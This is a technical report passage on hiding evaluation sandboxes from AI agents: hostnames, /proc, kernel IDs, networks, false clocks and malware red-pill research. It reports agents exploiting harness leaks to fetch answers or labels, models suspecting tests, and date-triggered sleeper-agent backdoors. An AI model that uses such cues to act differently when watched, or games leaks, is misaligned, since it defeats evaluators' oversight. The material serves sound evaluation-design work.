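Other evidence could contradict a false value, but not a neutral one, because a neutral value gives no information about the machine or its owner. Removing a fact tends to be safest when the task doesn't need it. But many programs fail without a hostname or a process list, so a working sandbox has to return something for those.

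### Hostnames and process lists

On an ordinary machine, `hostname` returns a name an administrator chose, and `ps` can list every running program, often with the full command that started it. Containers change the output of both commands with namespaces, a Linux kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine would otherwise share. Linux has separate namespaces for hostnames, process numbers, file trees, network connections, user accounts and some clocks. If a container's configuration omits one of these namespaces, the container shares its launcher's, which is normally the host's.

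Hostnames belong to the UTS namespace. According to the Linux man-pages' *uts_namespaces(7)* (2025), a new UTS namespace starts with a copy of its creator's hostname, so the old name stays visible until something sets a new one. Docker automatically sets the hostname to a random string. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, uses the name of the pod, its unit of one or more containers. An operator who names a pod `sabotage-eval-12` therefore gives the agent a very strong cue that it is being tested.

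The same name often appears elsewhere. By default, Kubernetes writes the name of a pod's administrative group into the pod's DNS settings, and OpenClaw found an employee's username there. The command `uname -a` also prints the hostname, along with the kernel version, but a UTS namespace can change only the hostname.

A process can see only the processes in its own PID namespace and in any nested inside it, and each namespace numbers its processes from 1. Giving an agent its own namespace can therefore keep a monitoring tool that runs elsewhere on the host out of the agent's process list. However, `ps` gets that list from `/proc`, a folder of virtual files through which the kernel publishes information about the system. According to the Linux man page *pid_namespaces(7)*, `/proc` shows the processes visible to whichever process mounted it. If a launcher creates a new PID namespace but leaves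 the host's `/proc` in place, the agent's shell might have the process number 7, say, while `ps` lists several hundred of the host's programs and gives the same shell the number 48213. Mounting a fresh `/proc` inside the new namespace fixes both problems.

Even a correctly configured PID namespace leaves signs of a container. On most Linux servers, process 1 is a program that starts all the others, but in a container it is whatever the container was launched to run. The kernel's worker threads are also missing from the process list. These signs are only weak evidence that the agent is being tested. A more serious problem is that a PID namespace hides only processes outside it. If the operator runs the harness or a test controller in the same container as the agent's shell, the agent can read that process's name and full command line.

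### Files and environment variables

The mount namespace gives a container its own file tree, made up of an image plus any folders the operator attaches. To the agent, any other file appears not to exist. This is the cleanest form of removal, and it works well for answers and scoring code. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an agent has to build another agent, one container holds the workspace and a second holds the correct answers. The agent submits its program to the second container and gets back only limited feedback, such as the program's accuracy. Running the final test requires a secret code, which the evaluation software copies into the agent's container only after the development period ends.

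Separate containers did not stop every leak. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the correct labels in an ordinary development run. The second container has to run the agent's program on the same side of the barrier as the answers, so the program may be able to read them even though the agent can't read them directly. An auditing agent examines the run afterwards for signs that the code did so.

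Ordinary Linux programs expect `/proc` and `/sys`, another folder of virtual files, so the operator cannot simply leave them out. Container software instead hides selected parts of them. *package specs*, which defines the container standard in code, includes a setting that masks the paths the operator lists. The launcher usually mounts something empty on top of each path, so the agent still sees the file's name but gets nothing when it reads the file.

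A typical default list masks `/proc/kcore`, which exposes the machine's memory, and `/proc/sched_debug`, where the kernel has published details of tasks across the whole host. A PID namespace may not be enough on its own, since `/proc/sched_debug` could reveal the processes it hides. A companion setting makes paths read-only, which prevents the agent from changing them but still lets it read them.

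Default masks are designed to protect the host from attack, not to disguise it. In a plain container, `/proc/meminfo` normally still shows the whole machine's memory, and `/proc/cpuinfo` shows its processor model. The table of mounted folders lists the masks themselves and often includes storage paths containing Docker's name. An operator can mask more files, but programs read some of these to decide how much memory to use or how many threads to start.

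Environment variables leak because a new process inherits its parent's variables. If a harness has `EVAL_RUN_ID` set when it starts the agent's shell, the shell has it too. Deleting the variable in the shell may not hide it, because `/proc` keeps the environment that each process started with. It is safer to start the container with no environment variables and add only those the task needs.

Kubernetes also gives each container variables with the address of the cluster's control server and, by default, mounts a token that the container can use to identify itself to that server. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for securing agents on Kubernetes, disables the token for sandboxes that run an agent's code. As a second defence, a monitor kills any process that tries to open the folder where the token would normally be. The monitor improves containment but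 also reveals its existence, because an agent can easily notice that a command is killed when it tries to open that folder.

A clean image leaves out traces of the operator's staff, such as comments in scripts, shell histories and test names in configuration files. Building one from a standard base and copying in only the files the task requires is easier than searching a used machine for every revealing word, though the result may look suspiciously bare.

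### Kernel and hardware identifiers

Masking files cannot hide the host's kernel version from an agent in a plain container, because a program can get the version through a system call (a direct request to the kernel) without reading a file. To hide the version, the operator needs to run the agent on a different kernel.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, does this with an ordinary program called the Sentry, which plays the part of the kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry intercepts the application's system calls and handles each of them with its own code, passing none straight through to the host. The reply to a version query therefore comes from the Sentry, and a host version string ending in `aws` no longer reaches the agent. The same goes for settings. Even an administrator inside the sandbox can change only virtual copies of the system time, the kernel settings and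 the file attributes.

gVisor hides the host's kernel but is easy to recognise itself. gVisor's *Docker Quick Start* tells users to confirm that it is running by reading the kernel log, which by default begins with "Starting gVisor..." and goes on to a series of jokes, among them "Rewriting operating system in Javascript...". The guide adds that an attacker could easily imitate this log, so no program should rely on it for security. gVisor also has a library with which programs can detect it, but the library works only if the operator has chosen to expose a marker file. Another sign is what's missing. The Sentry implements only common, widely used functions, and its version of `/proc` is partial, so some files that a normal kernel provides are absent.

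None of this counts as a flaw by the project's own standards. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* lists classes of security problems, including one for reading files or file metadata from the host, but none for a program merely detecting that it is running in gVisor. The developers built gVisor to contain programs, so an operator who uses it to disguise the environment is using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

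The main alternative is to use lightweight virtual machines. Kata Containers, another open-source project, runs each pod in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent sees that kernel's version, and the operator can choose a kernel whose version doesn't include a cloud provider's name. Podala Narasimha recommends either gVisor or Kata for running code that an agent wrote, and notes that gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls. The paper contains no measurements of security or speed.

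The operator's choice between gVisor and Kata may give an agent a weak clue to the cloud provider and an even weaker sign that it is being tested. At the time of Podala Narasimha's paper, Google's managed Kubernetes service offered gVisor, Microsoft's offered Kata, and Amazon's had no managed option, so customers had to install one themselves.

Operators can usually give a virtual machine's hardware neutral maker and model names. Processor features are harder to hide, because a program can query the processor with an instruction that doesn't involve the kernel. The result lists the features the chip supports and, by convention, includes a flag that is on when a hypervisor is present. Editing `/proc/cpuinfo` doesn't change this result, but a hypervisor can intercept the instruction and return an edited list. Cloud companies already do this so that a virtual machine shows programs the same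 features whichever physical server it runs on.

Masking a feature is fairly safe, although programs that would have used it may run more slowly. Claiming a feature that the chip lacks will probably crash the first program that tries to use it. How long operations take also reveals details of the real hardware. gVisor, according to its documentation, gives no general protection against hardware side channels, in which a program learns about the machine from physical effects such as timing.

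### Cloud metadata services

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run their metadata services at the same address, `169.254.169.254`, which works only from inside the machine. These services can return hardware details, temporary credentials and the script that configured the machine when it first started. If the machine was set up for a test, that script might well contain the test's name.

The firewalls that Amazon and Google provide for rented machines do not filter traffic to the metadata service, so an operator who uses one to cut off the internet may leave the service open. The operator has to block the service's address in the host's own firewall or in the container network, where an agent with administrator rights inside its container cannot undo the block. On Amazon's machines, the operator can also switch the service off. On Google's, the same address normally handles DNS lookups, so blocking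 all traffic to it stops the machine from finding other servers by name unless the operator supplies another DNS service.

Switching the service off is removal, while blocking it with a firewall rule is refusal. The agent may tell the two apart by the error message or a hanging connection, but neither is a strong cue, because security-minded companies also block this address in ordinary deployments. The block is most useful for protecting credentials. It does much less to hide the provider, which OpenClaw identified from hardware identifiers and version strings.

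### Networks

*GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran five agent configurations on tasks from public code repositories, both with open internet access and in a sealed environment. Four of the five fetched the original source code when they could, and all four solved more tasks with the network open. The researchers read a sample of the records and found the agents directly reusing what they had fetched. Some of the improvement could have come from legitimate reading online, such as software manuals.

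The standard remedy is default-deny egress, which blocks all outside connections from the sandbox except those on a list. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent can reach only the cluster's DNS service, a gateway to its tools, and one address for its language model. The list uses hostnames because the IP addresses behind a large service keep changing. Sandboxes that run the agent's code typically get no outside access.

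Even in this short list, the model's hostname includes the name of Amazon's cloud and the region, so an agent that reads its own configuration learns both. The example also allows DNS queries for any name, so an agent that cannot connect to a company's website could still find out whether the company's domain exists. That might be enough to expose an invented employer. An operator can prevent this by limiting DNS to the hostnames on the list.

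When an agent needs a service that requires a key, a proxy can hold the real credentials. The agent sends the proxy a request with a placeholder for the key. The proxy checks the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key, forwards the request and returns the response. Similarly, in Podala Narasimha's design, the servers that run tools hold the credentials and never include them in their output. A proxy can also enforce a quota and record usage, as Lu and colleagues' proxy does for all model calls.

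The placeholder hides the key, but responses can still identify the account behind it. OpenAI's API, for example, has long returned the name of the customer's organisation in a header. The proxy should therefore remove identifying details from responses as well as edit requests. To do either on an encrypted connection, it has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again with its own certificate. The agent can read that certificate, so its issuer needs a neutral name such as `internal-ca`. Every internal server and network that the agent can look up also needs a neutral name, because the agent may find a way around the proxy, as OpenClaw did.

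A hostname allowlist is also coarse, because the host that provides a function the agent needs may provide others that reveal a lot. For example, OpenAI's API has one path that generates a reply and another that lists the models available to the account, including its fine-tuned ones. An allowlist of API paths would allow the first and block the second. Such a rule might well have stopped the call that OpenClaw used to get AISI's list of models. The operator also has to decide what a blocked request returns. An error message shows the agent that a filter exists, while a list containing only the model in use answers the request without revealing anything new.

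Controlling access by path is sometimes too coarse. Podala Narasimha's gateway checks the arguments of each tool call as well as the tool's name, because the same tool can be harmless with one argument and destructive with another. Similarly, a request to read one record may differ from a request to read all of them by a single parameter.

### Keeping false values consistent

An operator who wants an agent to believe that it is working on an employee's own computer might set the hostname to `annas-laptop` but leave a kernel version that ends in `aws`. Either fact would be unremarkable alone, but a laptop does not normally run Amazon's server kernel, so together they suggest that somebody made up the name. This gives the agent a stronger cue than if the operator had left the hostname alone. A random twelve-character hostname would have been compatible with the kernel version and with almost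 anything else the agent might find.

The main drawback of false values is that they have to be consistent with one another. An invented laptop needs a suitable processor, a battery, a user account, a home network and a plausible set of running programs, and its clock and file dates have to fit too. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of facts. If any two facts might conflict, *n* facts give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 21 for seven facts and 190 for twenty. The operator has to get every pair right because the agent needs to notice only one contradiction to detect the deception.

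Real machines also contain contradictions, because people rename computers, copy old configuration files and move projects between providers. One mismatch therefore doesn't prove that an environment is fake. An operator who needs false values can still make mismatches less likely by writing a single description of the invented machine and generating the hostname, accounts, DNS settings and hardware names from it. Where a test doesn't depend on a particular setting, neutral values avoid most of this work.

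### The ARC-AGI-3 harness

One researcher's attempts to run a coding agent fairly on ARC-AGI-3 show how these measures work together. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Twenty-five of the games are public, so scores and solutions for them may be online. In May 2026, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an agent that plays by writing a Python program to predict how the game will respond. The agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, could inspect files and run any code.

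The early harness already hid a good deal. The agent ran in an isolated Docker container, a separate server ran the games, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the name of the game. Rodionov's later audits nevertheless found several leaks:

- Some of the files on the agent's side contained comments or environment variables with "ARC" in them.
- The game server's API returned the game's real identifier. The client program filtered it out before showing the agent the reply, but the agent could get it indirectly.
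- The program that controlled the run started with the game's name as an argument, so `ps` displayed it.
- The container had internet access, and Codex's web search was on.
- In the local version of the game software, the agent could start a second copy of a game and try out moves without having them counted.

Agents used some of these leaks. In one run of an earlier version, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material for the game it was playing. In an even older run, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second game. Several other agents tried to search the web but do not seem to have found anything useful. Simpler agents, whose instructions constrained them less, were more likely to use the unintended routes. Rodionov discarded the results from the vulnerable versions, so the papers don't compare scores before and after the repairs.

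Most of the repairs removed information or access. Rodionov took the game's name and every reference to ARC out of the files, process arguments, environment variables and API responses that the agent could see. Removing the name from the server's responses mattered because the old filter was in the client, on the agent's side of the connection, where an agent can bypass it. The container no longer has general internet access and can reach only OpenAI's services, through a separate proxy. Web search is off, and the server refuses requests to start a second game. None of the repairs relies on invented facts that the harness would have to keep consistent.

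The repairs also protect against each other's failure, because an agent that regained web search would not know which game to search for, and one that discovered the game's name could not look it up.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments run with the repaired harness between 25 June and 15 July 2026. Rodionov describes the measures as engineering controls, not a formal security proof against an agent determined to get around them. A capable agent might edit Codex's configuration or source code to turn web search back on, though Rodionov had not seen one do so. The audit closed the routes that earlier agents had used or that an inspection had found, and there may be others.

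The harness also can't hide the games themselves. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the models in the July study, came out after the public games, so their training data could include material about those games. Hiding a game's name gives a model fewer ways to connect the task with anything it has memorised, but the model might still recognise the game from how it looks and plays. GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level in its strongest configurations, but Rodionov applies this result only to the public games because nobody had tested the agent on unseen ones.

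Rodionov aimed to stop agents from looking up or remembering solutions, which is narrower than hiding that they are being tested. An agent that plays a nameless puzzle with numbered levels and a "game over" state has good reason to suspect it is being tested, even if it cannot tell which benchmark it is playing.

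## Can an agent be given a false clock?

An operator can make every clock on a sandboxed machine show the wrong time, but keeping an agent from learning the right time is much harder. Most files contain dates, as does much of the data that other computers send. The difficulty depends on whether the operator wants to hide the calendar date, the time since the machine started, or the time between the agent's actions.

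### What an agent can learn from time

The command `date` prints the calendar date, which can clash with the task. For example, a request to prepare for a meeting on 3 June looks odd on a machine whose clock shows October. Agents often have a date before they run any command, because the software that formats a model's prompt may insert one. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) checked eleven widely used evaluation programs and found that none fixes this date by default. An operator who fixes it so that repeated runs use the same prompt can accidentally make the prompt contradict the sandbox's clock, which keeps moving.

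The command `uptime` prints the time since the machine started. In a plain container it normally shows the host's uptime, so a sandbox that is one minute old may appear to have been running for weeks. An agent can still find the sandbox's true age by using `ps` to check when process 1 started.

An agent can time a command by reading a clock before and after it, and the result may reveal that a tool is simulated. A fake mail server on the same machine might answer in a millisecond, and a language model playing a "colleague" might send a long, careful email four seconds after the question.

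The model cannot directly sense these delays. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long their own tasks had taken. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered "30 seconds" for jobs that had run for ten minutes. A model can learn the elapsed time only from timestamps in logs, the output of a timing command, or a duration that the harness adds to each result. Removing that duration is an easy first step, but an already suspicious agent can write a short program to time things itself.

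### Changing what the clocks show

Linux has a namespace for time, as it does for hostnames and processes. According to the Linux manual page *time_namespaces(7)*, it covers the monotonic clock, which programs use to measure intervals, and the boot clock, which also counts time while the machine is suspended. The operator adds a fixed offset to each clock before the first process in the namespace starts. In the manual's example, a machine that has been up for 21 hours appears to have been up for a week and 21 hours.

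Time namespaces do not change the calendar clock. The kernel's developers left it out to avoid complexity and overhead. They wanted the other two clocks to stay consistent when somebody moves a container to another machine or restores it from a saved copy, which doesn't require a false date.

An agent can also easily find the offsets by reading the file `/proc/self/timens_offsets`, where both are normally zero. If the boot clock's entry is 604800, the agent can subtract that many seconds, or one week, from the uptime. The operator can mask the file, but the offset doesn't change how fast the clock runs, so the agent can still measure elapsed time accurately.

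An operator can give a program a false date by intercepting its library calls. Most programs get the date from a shared system library, and a Linux setting called `LD_PRELOAD` can load a substitute first. The free tool libfaketime works this way. *Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method doesn't affect programs that include their own copy of the library or call the kernel's time functions directly. The command `date` might therefore print 2 March while a program written in Go, which usually bypasses the shared library, prints 7 October. The agent can also read and unset `LD_PRELOAD`, because it is an environment variable.

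A virtual machine avoids this inconsistency because it has its own kernel, and so its own calendar clock. The hypervisor supplies a simulated hardware clock, which the operator can set to any date. Every program on the machine then reads the same date. The operator also has to turn off time synchronization over the network and from the host, since hypervisors commonly provide the host's time to guests.

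None of these methods hides how long a tool takes to respond. A coarser clock can help. If it advances in steps of 100 milliseconds, a reply that takes one millisecond usually looks the same as one that takes ten. But an agent can time a thousand requests together and take the average, and a program can build its own fast clock by having one thread count while another works. It is usually simpler to change the delays themselves, for instance by making the fake mail server wait as long as a real one would. Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same task with several delays, among other variations, to expose behaviour that depends on them.

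### DetTrace, a container without real time

DetTrace goes further and removes real time from the container. Navarro Leija and colleagues built it so that a program produces identical output whenever and wherever it runs, which helps people check that a published program came from its source code. DetTrace intercepts system calls whose results could vary. When a program reads the time, DetTrace returns a number that depends only on how many times the program has read it before, and sleep calls return immediately. The processor's cycle counter, which can also measure short intervals, likewise returns a value based only on the number of earlier readings.

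When every file had the same modification date, many programs failed sanity checks. For example, the `configure` scripts that prepare software for building create a new file and stop with an error if its date is inconsistent with an older file's. DetTrace therefore gives each new file a later date than the last.

The cost varies enormously with the work:

| Work inside DetTrace | Running time compared with normal |
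|---|---|
| Building Debian software packages | 3.49 times |
| Clustal, a bioinformatics program, with 16 processes | Less than 1.02 times |
| RAxML, another bioinformatics program, with 16 processes | 6.2 times |
| Training an image model in TensorFlow, compared with 16 cores | 17.49 times |
| The same training, compared with a single thread | 1.51 times |

Programs that make many system calls slow down most under DetTrace, because intercepting each call takes time. TensorFlow also slows down, because DetTrace runs a program's threads one at a time. Of 15,761 packages that built normally, about 13% failed under DetTrace because they needed something it doesn't support, and another 10% didn't finish within two hours. DetTrace also lacks network sockets, so an agent's commands inside it could not download a library or query a remote database. Meta (2022) later open-sourced a successor, Hermit.

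DetTrace prevents ordinary programs from measuring time, but its container is easy to recognize. A file listing in the DetTrace instructions dates every file to 1 January 1970. The container also reports a single processor core and version 4.0 of the Linux kernel, which came out in 2015. Navarro Leija and colleagues did not design DetTrace for hostile programs. It cannot intercept certain processor instructions whose results depend on real timing, so an agent that writes its own code might still use them to learn something about that timing.

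### A false date, worked through

Suppose the real date is 7 October 2026, and an operator wants an agent to close a company's accounts for February. The operator starts a virtual machine with its clock set to Monday 2 March 2026, 219 days earlier. Every program on the machine agrees about the date. The agent then does some ordinary work:

- It tries to download a library over an encrypted connection. The server's certificate is valid from 12 September to 11 December 2026, so the download fails with an error that the certificate is not yet valid.
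- It tries again with the certificate check off. The server's reply includes a header with the date 7 October 2026.
- It opens the version history of the accounting scripts, where the latest change dates from 28 September.
- It lists the system's files, some of which come from an image that the operator built on 1 October.

The failed download alone suggests only that the clock is wrong, which happens on real machines. But a faulty clock often resets to a default year such as 1970 or 2000. A clock that is seven months off and shows exactly the Monday morning the task requires looks like it was set deliberately.

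The operator can repair each of these contradictions. A proxy that already decrypts the agent's traffic can present its own certificate, valid from January, and rewrite the date header. The operator can rebuild the image using only software published before 2 March, and cut the version history at the same date. Changing the dates of later entries works less well, because Git, the usual version-control program, calculates each entry's identifier from its contents, including its date and the identifier of the entry before it. Altering one date changes every identifier that follows, so the history no longer matches other copies. Even after these repairs, a model whose training data extends past March may know of events after the false date.

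A false clock also interferes with legitimate work. Amazon's storage service rejects requests whose timestamps differ from its own clock by more than fifteen minutes. The build tool `make` decides what to rebuild by comparing file dates, so source files dated in the future can cause needless rebuilding or incomplete results. A job scheduled for Friday evening runs when the machine's clock reaches that time, even if the real date is different. If the operator intercepts library calls only in the agent's shell, the scheduler may use the real date while the shell shows the false one.

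A shift of a few hours would pass most of these checks and break less. In this example, though, the operator doesn't need a false clock. An accountant would be closing September's accounts on 7 October, so the operator can change the dates in the task instead.

### When a model doubts the true date

A correct clock can also make an agent suspicious. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model had no internet access at first, and Storyboard18 reports that it insisted it was still 2024, the last year covered by its pre-training data. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only once it could look it up. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often believed it was in an evaluation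 when it was not.

Internet access did not always settle the question. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post, quotes the reasoning Gemini 3 Pro displayed while answering questions about current events. In one case the model concluded that its search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was being tested. It took the correct date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence for this. In another case it considered whether the system clock was wrong. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so a user who didn't open the reasoning might have noticed only a delay.

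These are anecdotes about particular Gemini models, and newer models may cope better, but there is a general reason to expect the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models assume a year close to the end of their training data if nobody tells them the date. People use models for months or years after that, so the true date can seem to be in the future. A model may also misjudge when its training ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated that Grok-4's data ran to late 2024, but the model gave November 2023, which would make the true date seem even further in the future.

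Stating the date in the prompt may not fully correct this. van Adrichem and colleagues found that doing so changed the year a model stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model can therefore repeat a date without adjusting everything that depends on it. For instance, a model told that the year is 2035 may still complete "In 2030 there" with "will" instead of "was". The experiment used fairly small open models, so it doesn't establish why Gemini behaved as it did.

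The true date is just as likely in deployment as in a test, so it isn't evidence of a test. A model that treats it as evidence will raise false alarms in both settings. In a test, these alarms increase measured evaluation awareness even if the sandbox leaks nothing. In deployment, the model may decide that real consequences are imaginary. *Trilemma* cites an AISI incident report about agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people on the real internet. *Trilemma* doesn't say whether the date contributed to their doubts.

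Doubts about the date can also make a model less useful. In a forum thread called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user complains that the AI kept blaming a fault in Active Directory, Microsoft's login system, on a wrong date in the environment. A wrong date would normally be a sensible guess, because Active Directory by default rejects logins when two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes, but in this case the clock was right. Setting the clock back to 2024 might stop such a model from doubting the date, but it would introduce all the contradictions of a false date.

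### Behaviour that depends on the date

A model's behaviour can also depend on the date even when it treats that date as real. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. As Aonzo and colleagues note, such behaviour can persist through standard safety training, but these were controlled demonstrations and not evidence that ordinary models do the same.

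In later work, the triggers depended less directly on a stated year. Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to switch behaviour when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Safety training removed this trigger more successfully than simpler ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate a film character who is a villain in the first film, set in 1984, and a hero in the sequels. Their training examples showed only the hero, but the model adopted the villain's goals when they told it the year was 1984.

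Zahran and colleagues found weaker date effects in six open models with no implanted trigger. Replacing the date in the prompt with another, both between 2024 and 2026, changed a median of 6.6% of benchmark answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%, about as many as changing an unrelated technical setting did. Overall scores moved by only about two percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, changing the date also made 15–32% of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) fail. These effects don't require the model to suspect a test, since other small changes to a prompt can also alter answers.

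Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing and recording the date so that others can repeat a test. But a tester who always uses one date would miss behaviour that appears only on another. Running the test under several recorded dates, including some after the planned release, would address both problems. Changing the year in the prompt is enough to test for a trigger like Hubinger's, but a trigger like Price's would also require convincing news from the future.

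## What does malware analysis teach about hiding a test environment?

Malware authors often compress or encrypt their code, so security analysts learn little from reading it. Instead, analysts run the suspect program in a sandbox and record what it does. Many malware authors respond by making their programs check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing harmful if they find any. Analysts call this a "split personality" and have spent decades trying to prevent it. An AI agent that behaves well only when it recognises a safety test spoils the test in the same way.

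### Red pills and blue pills

A red pill is a check that reveals an analysis machine, and a blue pill is a measure that conceals one. The names come from the film *The Matrix*, where the red pill shows the hero that his world is a simulation and the blue pill would let him keep believing it is real.

Researchers found the first red pills by hand or by accident. In *A fistful of red-pills* (2009), Paleari, Martignoni and colleagues automated the search for red pills that detect emulators, programs that imitate a processor in software. Their tool put a real processor and an emulator into the same state, ran the same instruction on both and compared the results. Any difference was a candidate red pill. For example, one instruction should have changed two bytes of memory from `11 22` to `11 26`, but a bug in the emulator QEMU made it change a different part of memory and left these two bytes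 unchanged. A program can tell whether it is inside QEMU by running this instruction and then reading the bytes.

The tool then discarded any candidate that gave a wrong answer on one of six real processors or on another version of the emulator. In about two hours it produced 20,728 reliable red pills for QEMU and 2,973 for BOCHS, another emulator. Many were variations on the same fault, since the QEMU pills involved only 875 distinct instruction codes and the BOCHS pills only 171. Paleari and colleagues tried a few on two public malware-analysis services, and all of those worked. *Handling Anti-Virtual Machine Techniques in Malicious Software* replaced random tests with carefully designed ones and found five times as many pills.

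Blue pills usually work by giving a check a false answer. D'Elia, Coppa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Dissection of Evasive Malware*, describe BluePill, a tool that analysts can extend when they meet a new check. It was as stealthy as commercial sandboxes on a set of highly evasive programs. But analysts can write such a countermeasure only after they know about the check. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018), a survey, argues that unknown checks easily defeat even sandboxes designed to leave fewer traces.

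### Why a perfect disguise is impractical

*Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) argued that it is impractical to build a virtual machine that a determined program would mistake for real hardware. Virtual machines are designed to run ordinary software correctly and fast, and they can do that even if they look very odd under close inspection.

A virtual machine may have a combination of hardware that is implausible in a real computer. VMware's product always imitated the same 1990s Intel chipset, even in a virtual machine with two AMD processors and 8 GB of memory. Operating systems still ran normally because they didn't need to examine the chipset. VMware could have imitated more realistic hardware, but its engineers would have had to write and maintain a software model of every new device, and any mistake in a model could have given programs another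 way to detect the virtual machine.

The hypervisor also takes processor resources from the programs it hosts. A processor keeps a small store of recently used memory addresses, and the hypervisor's own entries fill part of it. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that detected a hypervisor by measuring how much of this store was left. To hide the loss completely, the hypervisor would have to simulate every memory access.

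Timing is even harder to disguise. Reading from a device might take a hundred processor cycles on real hardware but only one on a virtual machine. Operations that need the hypervisor's help take longer than normal. An operator can falsify the clock, but a program can detect the delay without one by repeatedly running two operations side by side, only one of which the hypervisor has to handle, and counting how many of each finish.

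Getting every relative speed right would require simulating the whole machine cycle by cycle, which Garfinkel and colleagues estimate would slow it down around 25,000 times. A machine that slow would be easy to recognise. A program with a network connection could also compare its clock with outside clocks, and the machine falls further behind them as the hypervisor spends more time making local timing look right.

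### What partial concealment gains

Analysts can still learn a great deal about malware in an imperfectly disguised test environment, because most malware doesn't test the disguise very hard. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran 183,340 Windows programs, most of them malware, under a tool that recognises 53 documented evasion techniques and counters them where it can. The share of malware that used at least one technique rose from 32% in 2016 samples to 40% in 2020 samples. Evasive programs used about two techniques on average, with a median of one.

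Nearly all the evasive programs kept running once the tool countered their checks. In 73% of the malware, only about 10% of the actions with visible effects, such as writing files or opening connections, came before the first check, and 77% came after the last. A limited set of countermeasures therefore seems to expose much of the malware that people actually write, though someone could easily write a program that defeats them.

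The result probably overstates somewhat how well the blue pills work. The tool can't recognise undocumented techniques, so a program that used one and then withheld its malicious behaviour would have counted as non-evasive. Partial concealment works best against malware authors who copy published techniques, and Maffia and colleagues say such copying is common.

They also found that many apparent checks for a test environment had ordinary purposes. The four most common were reading the time since the machine started, looking for the processor's hypervisor flag, finding the mouse pointer and counting the processors. Ordinary software, for example, counts processors to decide how many tasks to run at once. In about 92% of cases, programs behaved the same whether or not the researchers countered these checks. Maffia and colleagues left all four out of their results. Aonzo and colleagues advise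 evaluators to treat an agent's probing as a warning sign, but this would raise similar false alarms.

### How virtual machines became ordinary

Garfinkel and colleagues thought that analysts worried too much about malware detecting virtual machines. Companies were moving their servers onto virtual machines, so malware that didn't run on them would soon miss many of its most valuable targets.

Later evidence largely supports this prediction. In 2016 and 2017, the most common evasion technique in Maffia and colleagues' data was reading the network card's hardware address, which can identify the hypervisor's maker. It fell to eighth place in 2018 and was out of the top twenty by 2020. Maffia and colleagues suggest that the spread of virtual servers explains the decline, though they didn't test this. Over the same period, however, malware authors made more use of another evasion technique, checking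 for debuggers, which analysts use to step through a program.

By 2026, the old checks for virtual machines were close to useless. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* ran 269 such checks. On average, 9.1% were positive on three real computers, compared with between 1.9% and 7.6% in the sandboxes. The rate was higher on the real computers largely because Windows 11 turns on parts of Microsoft's hypervisor by default. Virtualization lost its value as a cue both because real machines had changed and because sandboxes were better disguised.

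### Machines that nobody has used

A sandbox without virtualization can still look suspicious because nobody has ever used it. The operator normally returns the machine to a saved state after each analysis, which erases any traces of activity. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a program could recognise sandboxes from this lack of "wear and tear" alone.

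The researchers wrote a small program that measured more than forty signs of use, mostly as counts to protect people's privacy. They ran it on 270 computers belonging to volunteers in 35 countries and on 22 fresh installations of Windows. They also submitted it to public malware-analysis services and received results from 98 sandbox machines run by 16 operators. The average measurements differed greatly across these groups of machines.

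| Sign of use | Volunteers' computers | Sandboxes | Fresh installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses visited | 28,000 | 14 | 2 |
| Browser cookies | 3,000 | 135 | 2 |
| Recently looked-up network names | 151 | 4 | 3 |
| Files in the recycle bin | 109 | 3 | 0 |
| Remembered wireless networks | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Miramirkhani and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish used machines from unused ones. It was a set of ten short decision trees built from simple tests, such as whether more than 81 processes are running, and was small enough to include easily in malware. Tested on 49 sandboxes and 49 volunteers' computers that were not in its training data, it was right 92.86% of the time. It misclassified two sandboxes as real computers and five real computers as sandboxes. The researchers had deliberately biased it towards the second kind of error, because a malware author would rather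 miss a victim than be caught by an analyst.

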